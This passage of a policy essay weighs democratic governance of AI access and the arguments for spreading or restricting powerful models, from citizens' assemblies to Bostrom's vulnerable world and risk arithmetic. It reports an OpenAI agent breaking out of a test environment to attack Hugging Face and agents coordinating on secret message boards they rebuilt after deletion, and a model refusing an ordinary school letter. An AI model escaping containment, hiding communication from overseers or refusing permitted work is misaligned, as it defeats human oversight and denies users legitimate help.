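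The last objection is that democracy is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. Lin describes an algorithm, widely used in American hospitals, that systematically directed fewer medical resources to Black patients. A vote among all patients might have kept it, because most were not Black. Lin replies that Himmelreich is thinking mainly of elections and adding up votes. A small, representative group that hears evidence and holds a moderated discussion can give a minority's experience more weight, and studies suggest such groups can overcome some individual biases. Lin is less sure about who would choose the groups' questions, or whether companies and governments would follow answers they disliked.

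Himmelreich recommends more democratic administrative and executive bodies rather than leaving AI to the companies, so the disagreement is largely about which institutions should govern it. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight "traps", common skeptical arguments that seem plausible but rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratizing AI may have real drawbacks but warn against dismissing it too early. Asking which design an objection applies to is one safeguard against that. High costs are a good argument against consulting everyone about everything, but a weak one against paying 100 people to settle one important question. Doubts about expertise are harder to resolve through design, and they apply to parliaments as well.

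### From legislatures to citizens' assemblies

Legislatures can already make binding decisions about access to AI. In 2019, San Francisco's elected officials banned police from using facial recognition, in an ordinance that also called for meaningful public input before the city acquired other surveillance technology. But legislation can stall over old political disputes, as Seger and colleagues note, and a law generally applies only within the jurisdiction that passed it. Lin adds that lawmakers struggle to keep up with the technology and that American policy often favors industry and the highest earners over everyone else.

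An online consultation is cheaper and can include many more people. But participants choose whether to take part, so a campaign group or an industry can fill it with supporters. AI may help by sorting thousands of comments or finding points on which opponents agree. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) concludes that AI can do some of this in carefully designed settings, but not yet reliably in general use. AI can also persuade people on a large scale or flatten the differences between their views. The paper therefore argues that AI should support people's deliberation and leave the decisions to them.

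A citizens' assembly chooses its members by lot to address the problem of relying on volunteers. The organizers define the question and the population it concerns, then draw a sample that matches the population on characteristics such as age and region. Members hear from experts and interested groups, discuss the question with the help of moderators, and agree on recommendations or rules. Variants include the citizens' jury, which is small, meets for longer and usually writes a report, and the deliberative poll, which brings together more people for fewer meetings and surveys their opinions at the end.

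None of these methods guarantees the public any power, since whoever commissions an assembly can ignore it. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, measure that power with their Democracy Levels, a scale inspired by the one for self-driving cars. They illustrate it with rules about persuasion by AI, while the table applies the scale to a decision about who may use a new hacking model.

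| Level | What the public process does | What happens to the hacking model |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company picks the users. |
| L1 | Informs the decision | An assembly recommends access rules, and the company takes what it likes. |
| L2 | Writes rules that apply by default | The rules take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand. |
| L3 | Makes binding decisions | The company must follow the rules if it is technically and legally possible. |
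| L4 | Starts automatically | Any model above an agreed danger threshold triggers a binding assembly. |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Democratic bodies also decide when assemblies meet and how they work. |

A company can be at different levels for different decisions, and a higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding anyone to the decision of a group that was unrepresentative, badly informed or easy to manipulate. The company must also be able to carry out the decision, and the public has to know about the process and trust it. These conditions are hard to meet for a question like the hacking model, where some of the evidence would be dangerous to publish. An assembly might have to rely on a summary from people with security clearance, which would make its reasoning harder for outsiders to check.

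### What publics have said so far

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for a model to follow. The participants, chosen to be roughly representative of the country, proposed principles on a website and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic merged duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result. Roughly half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's existing constitution. In tests, the research model showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's principles and was about as good at language and mathematics.

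The exercise had little effect on the product people used. According to Ovadya and colleagues, one clause from it went into the training of a model that Anthropic deployed. Anthropic set the question and could choose what to keep, which puts the exercise at L1.

In 2019, Britain's National Institute for Health Research convened two citizens' juries of 18 people each, which met for five days to consider whether it matters more for an AI system to be accurate or to explain its decisions. The jurors favored accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors to patients. For hiring and for decisions about offenders, they gave explanations at least as much weight. Their conclusions were not binding, but they show why it matters to ask people about particular uses of AI, since a general question about whether AI should explain itself would have missed this difference.

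Neither exercise dealt with who should be able to use a powerful model. A survey by two research organizations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, came closer. Published in March 2025, it found that 88 percent of 3,513 UK residents thought it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. In an October 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5 percent favored fast, unregulated development.

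These large majorities favor public control, but they are weaker evidence about access. British respondents were told that the product was dangerous, and Americans were asked about building AI at all. Someone could want regulators to be able to withdraw a harmful product and still want to download most models freely. To learn what people think about access, pollsters would have to name a capability and describe the downsides of each option, such as more cyberattacks if everyone can have the model and more power for its owner if only a few can.

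### Which public decides?

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition in policing mostly affected the people who had elected the officials who passed it, but the weights of an AI model can reach almost every country on the day they are published. Political theorists call the question of who should take part in a collective decision the boundary problem, and their main answers lead to very different results for AI.

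According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it. For a very capable open-weight model, that could mean nearly everyone alive. Lin accepts that including them all would be extremely difficult and treats the principle as an aspiration. The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people who must obey the decision. An American law on publishing models would mainly bind companies and people in the United States, so Americans could decide it alone. This is much easier to organize, but it would give Kenyans no vote on a law that could harm them. Criminals could attack a hospital in Kenya with a model that American voters chose to release, or the hospital could lose a useful model that those voters chose to restrict.

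Seger and colleagues suggest that an assembly chosen by lot could represent the whole world. An assembly of 1,000 members, drawn in proportion to population, would have about 180 from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. The American government would probably not let such a body give orders to American companies, and there is no world government to force it to. Members from countries that punish dissent might also be afraid to speak, although Seger and colleagues report that some citizen deliberation takes place even under authoritarian governments.

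Treaties are more realistic because governments can enforce them at home. But they give a dictator the same standing as an elected president, and when states vote, a small country's vote can count as much as India's. A treaty could still set minimum rules and let each country's public decide the rest.

How widely people are consulted on a decision about AI should depend partly on how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed. A city can decide whether its police use facial recognition, and a country can switch off a hosted service within its borders. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model affects other countries permanently, so people outside the developer's country have a stronger claim to a say in it. They also have an interest in a decision to withhold a model. That decision can be reversed, but a later release would come too late for patients who needed the model in the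 meantime.

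## The case for giving everyone powerful AI

Many people who want wide access to powerful AI would not wait for the public to vote on it. They think the world is safer when everyone can use the best models than when only a few can. Some expect rival users to hold one another in check. Others want tools that no government can take away, or worry that unequal access makes unequal citizens, or believe that a society that shares knowledge copes better with trouble. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and they don't all apply to the same AI capabilities.

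### Rivals who check one another

Mark Zuckerberg gave the best-known version of the first argument in Meta's August 2026 letter on "superintelligence", or AI that surpasses human ability. Some developers hope to make such a system safe by aligning it, which means training it to have good values. Zuckerberg thinks no single system could be good to everyone, because people want incompatible things and the system would have to favor some people over others. As an example, he cites a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. He would instead divide power among rivals, as constitutional government does, so that nobody has to find a perfect ruler.

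Zuckerberg illustrates the idea with a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they ought to lose. If everyone had one, neither side could win through better representation, so the merits would decide the case. He expects the results to be fairer than today's, when one side often has more money and a more skilled lawyer.

The second step assumes that both sides have the same model and get about the same amount of work from their lawyers. It also assumes that the court can keep up. If a landlord and a tenant can each file 200 polished pages in an afternoon, a judge who reads 50 pages an hour needs eight hours to read the filings for one eviction. Above all, settling the dispute takes a judge whom neither side controls, whose orders people obey, and whose mistakes a higher court can correct.

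Zuckerberg applies the same argument to cybersecurity. One person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost any system. But if everyone had those skills, he argues, people would use them to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and all systems would become more secure than they are today.

But hacking has no judge, so the outcome depends on whether the repairs come before the attacks. Suppose 10,000 hospitals run the same faulty program and 99 percent install the repair within a week. The other 100 are still exposed, and an attacker with the same model as the defenders can look for them. Zuckerberg expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers, and sometimes better models. He also wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that engineers can patch critical systems early. That proposal is sensible, but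 it gives some defenders a head start instead of giving everyone the same AI at once. A thought experiment can't settle whether defenders gain more than attackers, which will take evidence from actual attacks.

The lawyer example is a good argument for wide access to legal help and to other abilities that people use against each other under enforced rules. It applies to hacking only if defenders are quick enough. It hardly applies to biological weapons, because when one person releases a dangerous virus, it doesn't help that a thousand others could have made one too.

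### Power over the system, and harms that come once

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralized AI for decades, shares Zuckerberg's goal but rejects the plan. He points out that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system. His comparison, quoted in Shimabukuro's roundup of reactions to the letter, is "home ownership in a company town."

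Goertzel's point applies to the landlord's and tenant's AI lawyers. The two sides are evenly matched, but both lawyers run on Meta's servers. Meta can raise the price of both lawyers, retrain them, or cut off one side's access, and being evenly matched gives neither side any power over Meta.

Publishing the weights addresses part of this, since Meta can't change a copy on somebody else's machine. Sharing out the computing power is harder. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) points out that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's supply. *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) notes that computers in the 1970s were getting smaller and spreading out, while leading AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centers.

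Zuckerberg's discussion of self-improving AI strengthens Goertzel's objection. He writes that a system working on its own efficiency could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. If it ran on 5 percent of the world's computers, it would then have more than five times the effective capacity of everybody else put together. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement with a minority of it, and commit the large majority to people's own goals. The balance among billions of users would therefore depend on how a few companies divide up their data centers. Zuckerberg says that no one person should decide how superintelligence is deployed, and he is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria for releasing models, but he acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled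 company.

Casey Newton, the journalist behind the newsletter Platformer, makes a different objection in *Superintelligence is a dragon*. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, says the letter doesn't explain how the scheme would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Checks and balances mostly work after something has gone wrong, as when the loser of a case appeals, a hacked company repairs its servers, or voters remove a government. Zuckerberg likewise proposes to adjust the strategy on biological and chemical weapons if harmful examples begin to emerge. By then many people might be dead, and nobody could withdraw the dangerous ability if it was in published weights.

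Zuckerberg would probably reply that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble with them, perhaps because there is little money in it. That is a fair reason to doubt that such attacks would become common. But one pandemic could kill more people than thousands of ordinary crimes, so even rare attacks may be too many. Some people may also have held back because they lacked the skill, which a powerful model could supply. He also wants tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of new treatments. These would help, but they can be done without giving everyone the dangerous ability.

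Newton's other complaint is that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who has AI, when companies still struggle to control it. In 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be in an isolated test environment attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI found that its agents had coordinated on secret message boards and rebuilt them after the company deleted them. In response to the letter, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, cited incidents of this kind, including one involving Meta's own model, and asked what made Meta think anyone could control something far more capable (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

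Zuckerberg answers that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinize them, the alignment problem must have been solved. This is the weakest step in the letter, because people have trusted plenty of products that turned out to be faulty, and a billion users could miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. He also hopes that agents with different goals will check one another. That would work better if they came from many separately trained models, because a billion copies of the same model may all fail in the same way.

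### Tools a government can't take away

The argument from liberty applies even without superintelligence. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein (2026), who works with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists in using AI, asks readers to imagine a dissident planning the next day's protest on her laptop. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read what she types, her government may demand the records, and a spy or rogue employee may steal them. Gladstein adds that the leading hosted models generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people. If the dissident runs a downloaded model instead, she needs no account, and her plans stay on the laptop.

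The Human Rights Foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, including Roya Mahboob of Afghanistan and Leopoldo López of Venezuela. Gladstein has seen activists without large staffs build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. These examples come from Gladstein, who helps run the program, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of how often such projects succeed.

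Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information. If it works, it would keep others from reading the dissident's plans, but a government could still block the service in the week of the protest. A government can block Hugging Face as well, but activists can pass each other a compressed copy of Muse Glimmer, Meta's small open-weight model, on a cheap memory stick.

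Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the personal agents activists need. Muse Glimmer partly fills this gap for anyone with a suitable home computer. It can carry out multi-step tasks offline, according to Sunnetci (2026) in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*. It doesn't help dissidents who own only a phone, and a local model is of little help if the police take the laptop with the plans still on it.

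Chinese models dominate much of the open-weight field, as HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 13* notes, so some activists are relying on companies that answer to an authoritarian government. Running such a model locally does not remove any political slant the developer trained into it.

One objection is that the secret police can download the same model and run it on far more computers. Gladstein answers that authoritarian states, China above all, already use AI for surveillance and censorship, so withholding open models would deprive the public of AI but not these states. This seems right for ordinary abilities such as writing, translation and programming, because a government that can pay for its own AI gains less from a free model than an activist who has no other.

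None of the projects Gladstein describes needs a dangerous capability. A dissident who wanted to search her phone for government spyware would come closer to needing one, because the skills overlap with hacking. That is a reason to make defensive security tools private and easy to get, but it doesn't justify offering help with making a pathogen. The liberty argument is mainly that people need a capable model that they can use unwatched and that nobody can withdraw. That model doesn't have to be the most powerful one.

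### Who gets to use AI

Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, worries about people who are free to use AI but still go without it. *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) cites reporting that rich people in affluent parts of the United States use AI more, while disadvantaged regions lag behind. Small shops have to wait for prices to fall before they can use AI agents, while Microsoft, which sells agents, estimates that 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies use them.

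Frazier's best examples come from the law, where Zuckerberg's thought experiment has a real counterpart. Landlords hire attorneys, but most tenants don't. In deportation cases, people with a lawyer are 35 percentage points less likely to be removed, although some of that gap may arise because lawyers pick cases they can win. AI could plausibly help people who have no lawyer. In a study by Julian Nyarko of Stanford, law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over those of fellow professors 75 percent of the time. Answering a question is easier than representing somebody at a hearing, but many tenants now have no help with either. Meanwhile, big law firms are developing their own models, and people who represent themselves often don't know whether they are allowed to use AI.

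Frazier imagines Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's attorney has used AI to draft an eviction notice, and her insurer has used it to deny her claim. She has a free chatbot that cuts her off after five exchanges. Frazier would give her a "Token Floor", a monthly allowance of AI use that the federal government buys in bulk. She could spend it with any certified provider, on legal help one month and business planning the next. Congress could pay for it with a charge on the revenue of the largest AI developers, or from the fund that already subsidizes broadband. Frazier prefers this to Sam Altman's idea of giving every citizen a share of OpenAI's computing power, because under Altman's plan a single company would control the supply.

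A floor guarantees everyone a minimum amount of AI use but doesn't limit how much anyone can buy. If Maria's allowance buys ten hours of AI work a month, her landlord can still buy a thousand hours from the same AI. How much this matters depends on the task. A lease is short, so hours beyond the first ten would probably add very little in an eviction case. In a patent dispute with a million documents, or a search for flaws in a large program, the extra hours could decide the outcome. The Token Floor would therefore do most for people with small, common problems, but it wouldn't produce the evenly matched opponents that Zuckerberg's lawyer example depends on.

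Zuckerberg doesn't want equal computing power in every field, because his answer to cyberattacks and bioterrorism is that police, armies and other defenders will have more of it than criminals. Here the argument from balance of power relies on a large gap in computing power, which is the problem according to the argument from equality.

Maria's allowance would also be limited to the United States. Trajano, in *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone*, writes that for Southeast Asia access is only the baseline, and that infrastructure, skills and institutions will determine who benefits. A free model is of little use to a clinic without reliable electricity, or to a farmer whose language it handles badly. Goertzel notes that Zuckerberg's "everyone" has exceptions, including export controls and early access for American security agencies. The letter does support controls on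 selling advanced chips abroad, to slow foreign laboratories. It is hard to argue that such controls give everybody the same chance, even if they are wise.

Equality is a strong reason to widen access to AI for uses such as legal advice and tutoring, where people are worse off if others have help and they don't. The same argument covers cybersecurity tools, because a small business owner is at a disadvantage if her competitors can protect their computers with AI and she can't. It doesn't extend to help making a nerve agent, since she loses nothing to her competitors by lacking it.

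### Shared knowledge and a tougher society

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, distrusts any plan that gives ordinary people only a safe, limited version of AI. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that a powerful model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model from the public and allow only a narrow service built on it. But the developer's staff would still have the full model, as would anybody who stole it or could afford to train one, which Howard estimated would cost about $100 million. He concludes that the rich and the unscrupulous would have full use of society's most powerful technology, while everyone else would be limited to services such as chatbots.

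Howard compares this to the time before the Enlightenment, when most societies kept education and power for an elite. The people who opened schools and voting to everyone took a risk, and Howard thinks the results proved them right. He would regulate the use of AI but not its development. If models are open, many more experts can study them, find their flaws and work on countermeasures.

Later events have weakened two of Howard's premises. He argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face was still being tested inside the company. Howard also wrote "We have time", citing an estimate that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was below 1 percent. By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the American government for a way to slow development.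 His point about the gap between the full model and the service has held up much better, and the gap becomes more serious as the full model gets stronger.

The Hugging Face attack, carried out by a private model, also gave Howard's side a good example. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* recounts that the company used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help work out how the intruder had got in. This is a single case, though, and the open-weight model helped investigate the break-in after it had happened.

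Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agrees with much of this but thinks spreading technology is not enough. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) defends "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and choosing ones that don't require handing more power to a central authority. He imagines a new virus in 2042. Pocket air testers get a software update to detect it, most buildings are already running filters, and any modern medical facility can soon make the vaccine from public instructions. Enough people wear masks or stay home when the tester warns them, and the outbreak dies away in two months without a world government or a lockdown.

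Buterin, who supports decentralization, also considers what happens if people decentralize AI and neglect defense. They may avoid a dictatorship, but where attacking is easier than defending, they live under a constant risk of catastrophe. Eventually someone may offer to protect them and then stay in charge permanently. This is a serious problem for Zuckerberg's argument, because if spreading a capability makes attacks easier, it can lead to the concentration of power it was meant to prevent.

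Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar position from a less dramatic view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to remain under human control and to change society over a long period, as electricity and the internet did. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many can obtain powerful AI, because too many people and organizations already know how to build it. They would focus instead on resilience, a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working.

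*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on the history of computer security. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software odd inputs to see what breaks, have for years found flaws faster than any human, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. It later gave up most of those restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. But encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, so wide access to it is easier to justify than wide access to a model that can plan an attack.

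Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone with the information needed for a biological attack still has to obtain materials and equipment and master laboratory techniques. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures would work whether the attacker's knowledge came from an AI model or a textbook, and whether or not the public had access to the model. Resilience is an excellent policy, but most of it is compatible with restricting dangerous capabilities, and it is not by itself a reason to release them.

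Wide access and resilience are more closely linked where defenders need the model itself, as in computer security. Narayanan and Kapoor include open releases among the measures that would help if AI is a normal technology. They concede that the same measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice suits a subsidy or a hosted service better than published weights, because a government that changes course can't recall copies of the weights.

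They also acknowledge that resilience is difficult because it takes work from many people. Legislators have to find the money, agencies have to cooperate, and schools and hospitals have to fix their computers. They don't think the American federal government is good at this. A fair comparison would therefore weigh the resilience a government is likely to achieve against restrictions as they are likely to work in practice.

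### What the advocates would still restrict

Most of these writers accept some limits on AI where it is most dangerous. Howard would require careful checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and suggests securing benchtop DNA printers if they prove able to produce a dangerous pathogen. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restricting the most advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Zuckerberg wants laboratories to keep reducing the biological and chemical risks in their models.

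Buterin proposes the most far-reaching safeguards. He would start with legal liability for the harm AI causes, and would extend it to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips, but not home computers, would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any of the three refused to sign, all the industrial chips would stop together, so nobody could use the system to switch off a single rival.

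Such a pause would not affect the dissident's laptop but would shut down most of Meta's data centers. Buterin can therefore support both wide access to modest models and an emergency pause on the largest ones. Zuckerberg's position is harder to apply, because he says access should be restricted only "when truly required" but doesn't name any ability that would require it. If a model's weights are to be published, someone has to decide before the release whether its abilities require restriction.

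## The case for restricting dangerous capabilities

People who want to restrict access to powerful AI usually name specific capabilities, chiefly help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. Most would leave nearly everything else unrestricted. For example, they would not object to a tenant using AI for legal help or a dissident running a private model on a laptop, as long as neither system could design a pathogen.

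Restricting only a model's dangerous capabilities is difficult once its weights are published, because the same weights contain all its abilities. A host can let everyone use a model for homework but only certain laboratories use it for virology. A developer that publishes the weights can't restrict individual uses this way unless it managed to keep dangerous knowledge out during training. A limit on one capability can therefore stop people from downloading a model that is also excellent at translation. This is the main drawback of the restrictionist position, and it grows as the best general models get better at dangerous things.

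Other people want to pause the development of advanced AI, often because they fear that developers will lose control of it. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Limits on access would do little to prevent a loss of control, since an AI that escapes its developer can do harm however carefully the developer chose its customers. A pause would not address the dangerous models that already exist. Some people support both measures, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want strict limits on who can get dangerous capabilities and reject a moratorium, because they expect governments to keep racing for AI's military advantages whatever companies promise.

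### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball more through luck than through wise policy.

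Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. It turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Partly for that reason, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. He asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

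Bostrom imagines a world in which people could have made nuclear weapons from common materials such as glass and batteries. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. The American government could have banned nuclear physics, but the physicists who lost their jobs would have speculated about the reason. Governments could have confiscated the materials, though never all of them. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom, or out of curiosity. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities, and police raid homes and execute anyone who owns the wrong materials. In his pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

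Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The world is currently exposed because the police can't reliably stop a small group from preparing an attack, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

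A weapon that is harder to make can still be a black ball if it does more damage. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive. If the same five could spend the year making a germ that would kill billions, he expects civilization would probably last only a few years. This is one reason restrictionists tend to worry more about biology than hacking.

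Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is skeptical that technology is moving toward easy nukes and warns against relying too much on governance. That doubt is fair. The thought experiment shows that a technology could be too dangerous to spread, but not that AI is one.

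AI also differs from Szilard's idea in a way that makes restriction more practical. In Bostrom's story, any inventive science student could eventually rediscover the secret. Few organizations can pay for the training run that produces a leading model's weights, so a developer can at least delay their spread. Bostrom himself expects little more than delay from secrecy. The general remedy he describes is surveillance, in the extreme case with a camera and microphone around everybody's neck and AI monitoring the video. He deliberately leaves the objections to that for another occasion. They are enormous, and they are also a reason to introduce milder restrictions early. Most people would find it easier to accept, for example, Bostrom's suggestion that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needed to own a DNA synthesis machine.

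### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose N people hold a dangerous capability, and each has a probability p of causing a disaster with it in a given year. The chance that a given holder causes no disaster that year is 1 − p. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them causes a disaster is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Holders (N) | Chance that each causes a disaster (p) | Chance of at least one disaster |
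|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

Each of the 100 holders in the top row is a thousand times more dangerous than any of the million people with a one-in-a-million chance, but the million together pose the greater risk. Cutting the million to 10,000 lowers that risk from 63 percent to 1 percent, even if nobody checks who the 10,000 are. The risk from a small group still grows over time, and reaches 63 percent if the 100 holders keep the capability for ten years.

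Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out an act of mass destruction and couldn't be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

The formula fails if the risks are not independent. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that nobody can cause a disaster with the capability, and a 10 percent chance that it works and gives each holder a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing one. The average risk per holder is still one in a million. But a million holders would produce a disaster about 10 percent of the time, not 63 percent, because their risks depend on the same unknown fact. If the capability did work, they would cause around ten disasters in a year. Imitation could also make the risks dependent. Bostrom notes that after one such attack, everybody would know that it could be done.

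The value of p is also very uncertain, and it depends on at least two things, whether a holder wants to cause a disaster and whether they can. If one person in 100,000 has the motive, and one in 1,000 of those people has the skill, then p is one in 100 million, and the chance that a million holders cause a disaster is 1 percent. If the same number of people had the motive but the model gave one in ten of them the skill, p would rise to one in a million and the risk to 63 percent.

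According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a January 2026 essay that a "disturbed loner" who wants to kill people usually lacks the discipline and skill, while a trained virologist is unlikely to want to. He fears that AI could raise the loner to the virologist's level. Amodei, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), acknowledges that many terrorists are fairly well educated, but he thinks the unskilled would have the most to gain from AI. He is not a neutral witness, because his company sells hosted access and would lose little if governments restricted open-weight models. Whether his argument holds depends on how much skill a model adds, which researchers have tried to measure in uplift studies.

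Uncertainty about p also means that a restriction on a capability this dangerous has to keep it from nearly everyone. Merely making it inconvenient to get may achieve very little. Bostrom calculates that halving the number of people with destructive motives would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many such people it would take to devastate civilization. Halving the number of holders would presumably help just as little. If p were known to be one in a million, halving the holders from a million to 500,000 would help much more, cutting the risk from 63 percent to 39 percent.

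### Openness and the race to build AI

The arguments so far concern people who would misuse AI, but Bostrom's 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, gave a reason for caution that applies even if every developer means well. By openness he mostly meant publishing algorithms and releasing source code as soon as practical. He expected this to do good in the near term, because more people could use the best methods at little cost. He worried about the period when developers come close to building superintelligence.

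If laboratories all know the same methods, they will be closer together in the race to develop powerful AI. Bostrom imagines that making an AI safe takes six months of work after everything else is finished. A laboratory that is a year ahead could stop to do that work and keep its lead, but one that is a month ahead would fall behind, perhaps to a competitor that skips the work. With more competitors near the front, it is likelier that at least one will skip it and harder for them all to agree to wait. A developer would also need a comfortable lead to choose safety measures that slow its AI down, for example if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

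Bostrom also credits openness with making it less likely that one small group will monopolize the benefits. He quotes Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, saying in 2015 that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI." Bostrom doubts that this works for technologies that favor attackers. If advanced biotechnology made it cheap to engineer a destructive organism and very expensive to protect against one, he would expect someone to release one eventually, and a release would become more likely as more independent groups got the technology.

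His conclusions are tentative, and he thinks developers should still be open about their safety techniques, their goals and how they govern themselves. They could even publish their research early on and stop when the danger got close, since the old results would have spread by then anyway. But this compromise gives up one of the main attractions of openness, because a developer that is free to stop sharing later hasn't promised to share.

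The race argument is stronger against publishing a leading laboratory's newest training methods than against releasing the weights of a finished model, because a competitor can learn something from the weights but much more from the methods. Misuse is the more serious worry about releasing weights, which may hardly affect the race if the model is a year behind the best.

### One release is enough

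Restrictions on a dangerous model can also fail because one well-meaning developer makes a mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread widely.

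A group of scientists may all want what is best for the world, and their judgments may be good on average. But when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and in a large group that member is probably too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

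Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to release it has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. With one such developer, the chance of a wrongful release is 5 percent, but with ten judging independently, it rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. This reasoning applies closely to published weights, because one release is enough to cause the harm and nobody can take it back.

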